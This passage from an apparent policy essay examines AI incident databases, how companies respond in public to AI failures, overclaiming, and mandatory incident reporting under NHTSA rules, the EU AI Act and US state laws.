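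Language models did most of the sorting, but this is probably a minor worry because they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. The more serious limit is that the incidents come from the databases, and so mostly from the news. The study can therefore detect a company's silence about a failure the public already knew of, but not a failure the company managed to keep secret.

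### How companies respond in public

In 2023, the AI Incident Database began tagging reports in which a developer or deployer responds to an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found 48 with a tagged response. That count overstates how often companies responded. Only five of the 163 tagged reports were official statements that a company had issued on its own initiative, and the others were mostly comments to journalists or reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers.

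The incidents behind the official statements included Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security robot that ran into a toddler at a shopping centre. The companies could hardly have denied any of these. Richards and colleagues add that the companies promised in their statements to learn from the failures but gave no details of what they had learned.

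One of the indirect responses concerned a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. Thomson Reuters and Amazon gave similar answers about their own products. All three answers are partly true, but a hospital that has to rebuild a model before it works has not bought what was advertised.

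Incidents were no more likely to get a response when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a response, because victims and politicians spoke up when there was no company to complain to.

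These percentages are rough because they cover only 48 incidents and tagging began years after many of them happened. A missing tag may mean that the company said nothing or that no editor looked.

### Three explanations

Overclaiming may hide failures. Consistent with this, companies rarely report their own incidents to investors and hardly ever issue a public statement. But companies that advertise modestly would also rather not publicize their failures, so this reticence alone doesn't show that overclaiming is the cause. The evidence also covers only incidents that reached a database. If overclaiming keeps failures out of the record altogether, no pattern in the databases could confirm or refute that, so people should be more cautious about asserting it.

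Bold claims may also have the opposite effect and attract scrutiny. Heavily promoted companies dominate the databases. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and Tesla has marketed its driver-assistance features boldly. But the companies with the most publicity also tend to have the most users, so they would have more failures to report even without special attention. The advertising cases are better evidence. Texas, for example, investigated Pieces because of the error rate it advertised.

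A third explanation is that attention follows the newest technology and leaves older scoring systems behind, whatever anyone claimed for them. The shift in coverage from robots to biased algorithms to deepfakes and chatbots fits this explanation best, but it isn't conclusive, because new technology also causes new harm. There are far more deepfake scams than there were in 2021, and databases should record them. To show that older systems are being neglected, we would need to know how often they still fail, which can't be learned from the databases.

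None of these studies measured overclaiming. Elsayed notes that there are no consistent criteria for deciding whether a firm is guilty of AI washing or how badly, and proposes developing some, possibly with software that compares marketing material with a system's performance. A proper test would rate a few dozen products on how far the vendor's claims exceeded the evidence, and would need an independent measure of how often each product failed and how many people used it. Researchers could then check whether failures of the overclaimed products were more or less likely to reach a database.

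For now, the third explanation has the most support, and it doesn't depend on overclaiming. The two may not be entirely separate, though, because the newest technology is usually also the most hyped, so coverage that follows novelty will look much like coverage that follows hype. If hype matters, the databases suggest that it changes which failures people hear about more than it reduces the total.

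### Does talk of extreme risk distract from present harm?

Coyne (2026) argues in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan policy brief, that an overemphasis on the most extreme possible consequences of AI, good and bad, is obscuring smaller problems that affect people now, such as errors in hiring, lending, criminal justice and child welfare. Coyne presents this as a fact about public debate and doesn't test it.

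In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

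This is good evidence against the public having a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a newsroom has a limited number of reporters and the AI Incident Database has a limited number of editors. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also different from following years of coverage.

The incident data don't support the charge much either. While stories about discrimination declined, reports of scams, deepfakes and chatbots that harmed their users increased. If something crowded out stories about biased hiring scores, it was mostly these other present harms.

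The best evidence that debate about extreme risk distracts from ordinary AI failures may be in legislation. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require a handful of leading developers to report incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, both cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. A company that sells benefit-fraud scores has nothing to report under either. But legislators might not have written a law about fraud scores otherwise, and they may have chosen a narrow law because it was easier to pass. New York City also regulated hiring software, though badly, when the debate about extreme risk was at its loudest.

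### What changes when reporting is compulsory

Carmakers' crash reports show how much more gets recorded when reporting is mandatory. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which driver-assistance software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The regulator's first data release covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes, 273 of them in Teslas, whereas the AI Incident Database took years to collect 41 Tesla crashes.

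The two numbers measure different things. The regulator's list includes many crashes that no newspaper would cover, and some that the software had nothing to do with. This breadth is also the rule's strength, because nobody has to decide whether the software was at fault before filing a report. By contrast, in most of the cases involving scores, failures dropped out of the record because nobody could connect the harm to the software.

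The crash reports still don't give crash rates, because NHTSA did not have the number of miles people drove with the software on. A carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data will also learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain, so a company can look worse because it has better information. Carmakers can ask NHTSA to withhold parts of their reports, and in 2025 NHTSA relaxed some of the requirements.

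The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty to report "serious incidents". Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes much of the software used in hiring, benefits and criminal justice. Article 55 places a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

| | US crash reports | EU reports on high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A serious crash with the software recently on | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system |
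| Who judges the link first | Nobody | The provider |
| Who sees the report | The public, with some parts withheld | The authorities |
| When it applies | Since 2021 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The EU dates are later than originally planned because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which in effect delays incident reporting for them too. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. They also note that the reports go to different parts of the EU system and that no one is required to combine or publish them.

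Schools, cities and hospitals can't use confidential reports to choose between products. Confidentiality may make companies report more candidly, and an unpublished report can still lead an authority to investigate. But Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that publicity changes behavior: injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the error gaps in their products after outside auditors published them.

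Any duty triggered by an incident also depends on somebody noticing the incident. A crash is easy to notice, but an applicant whom the software ranked too low gets the same rejection email as everyone else. For systems that score people, it would be more useful to require regular figures on how often the system was wrong. The law would have to explicitly require the error rate, because California already makes its benefits agency publish an assessment of its fraud tools, and the agency left that figure out.
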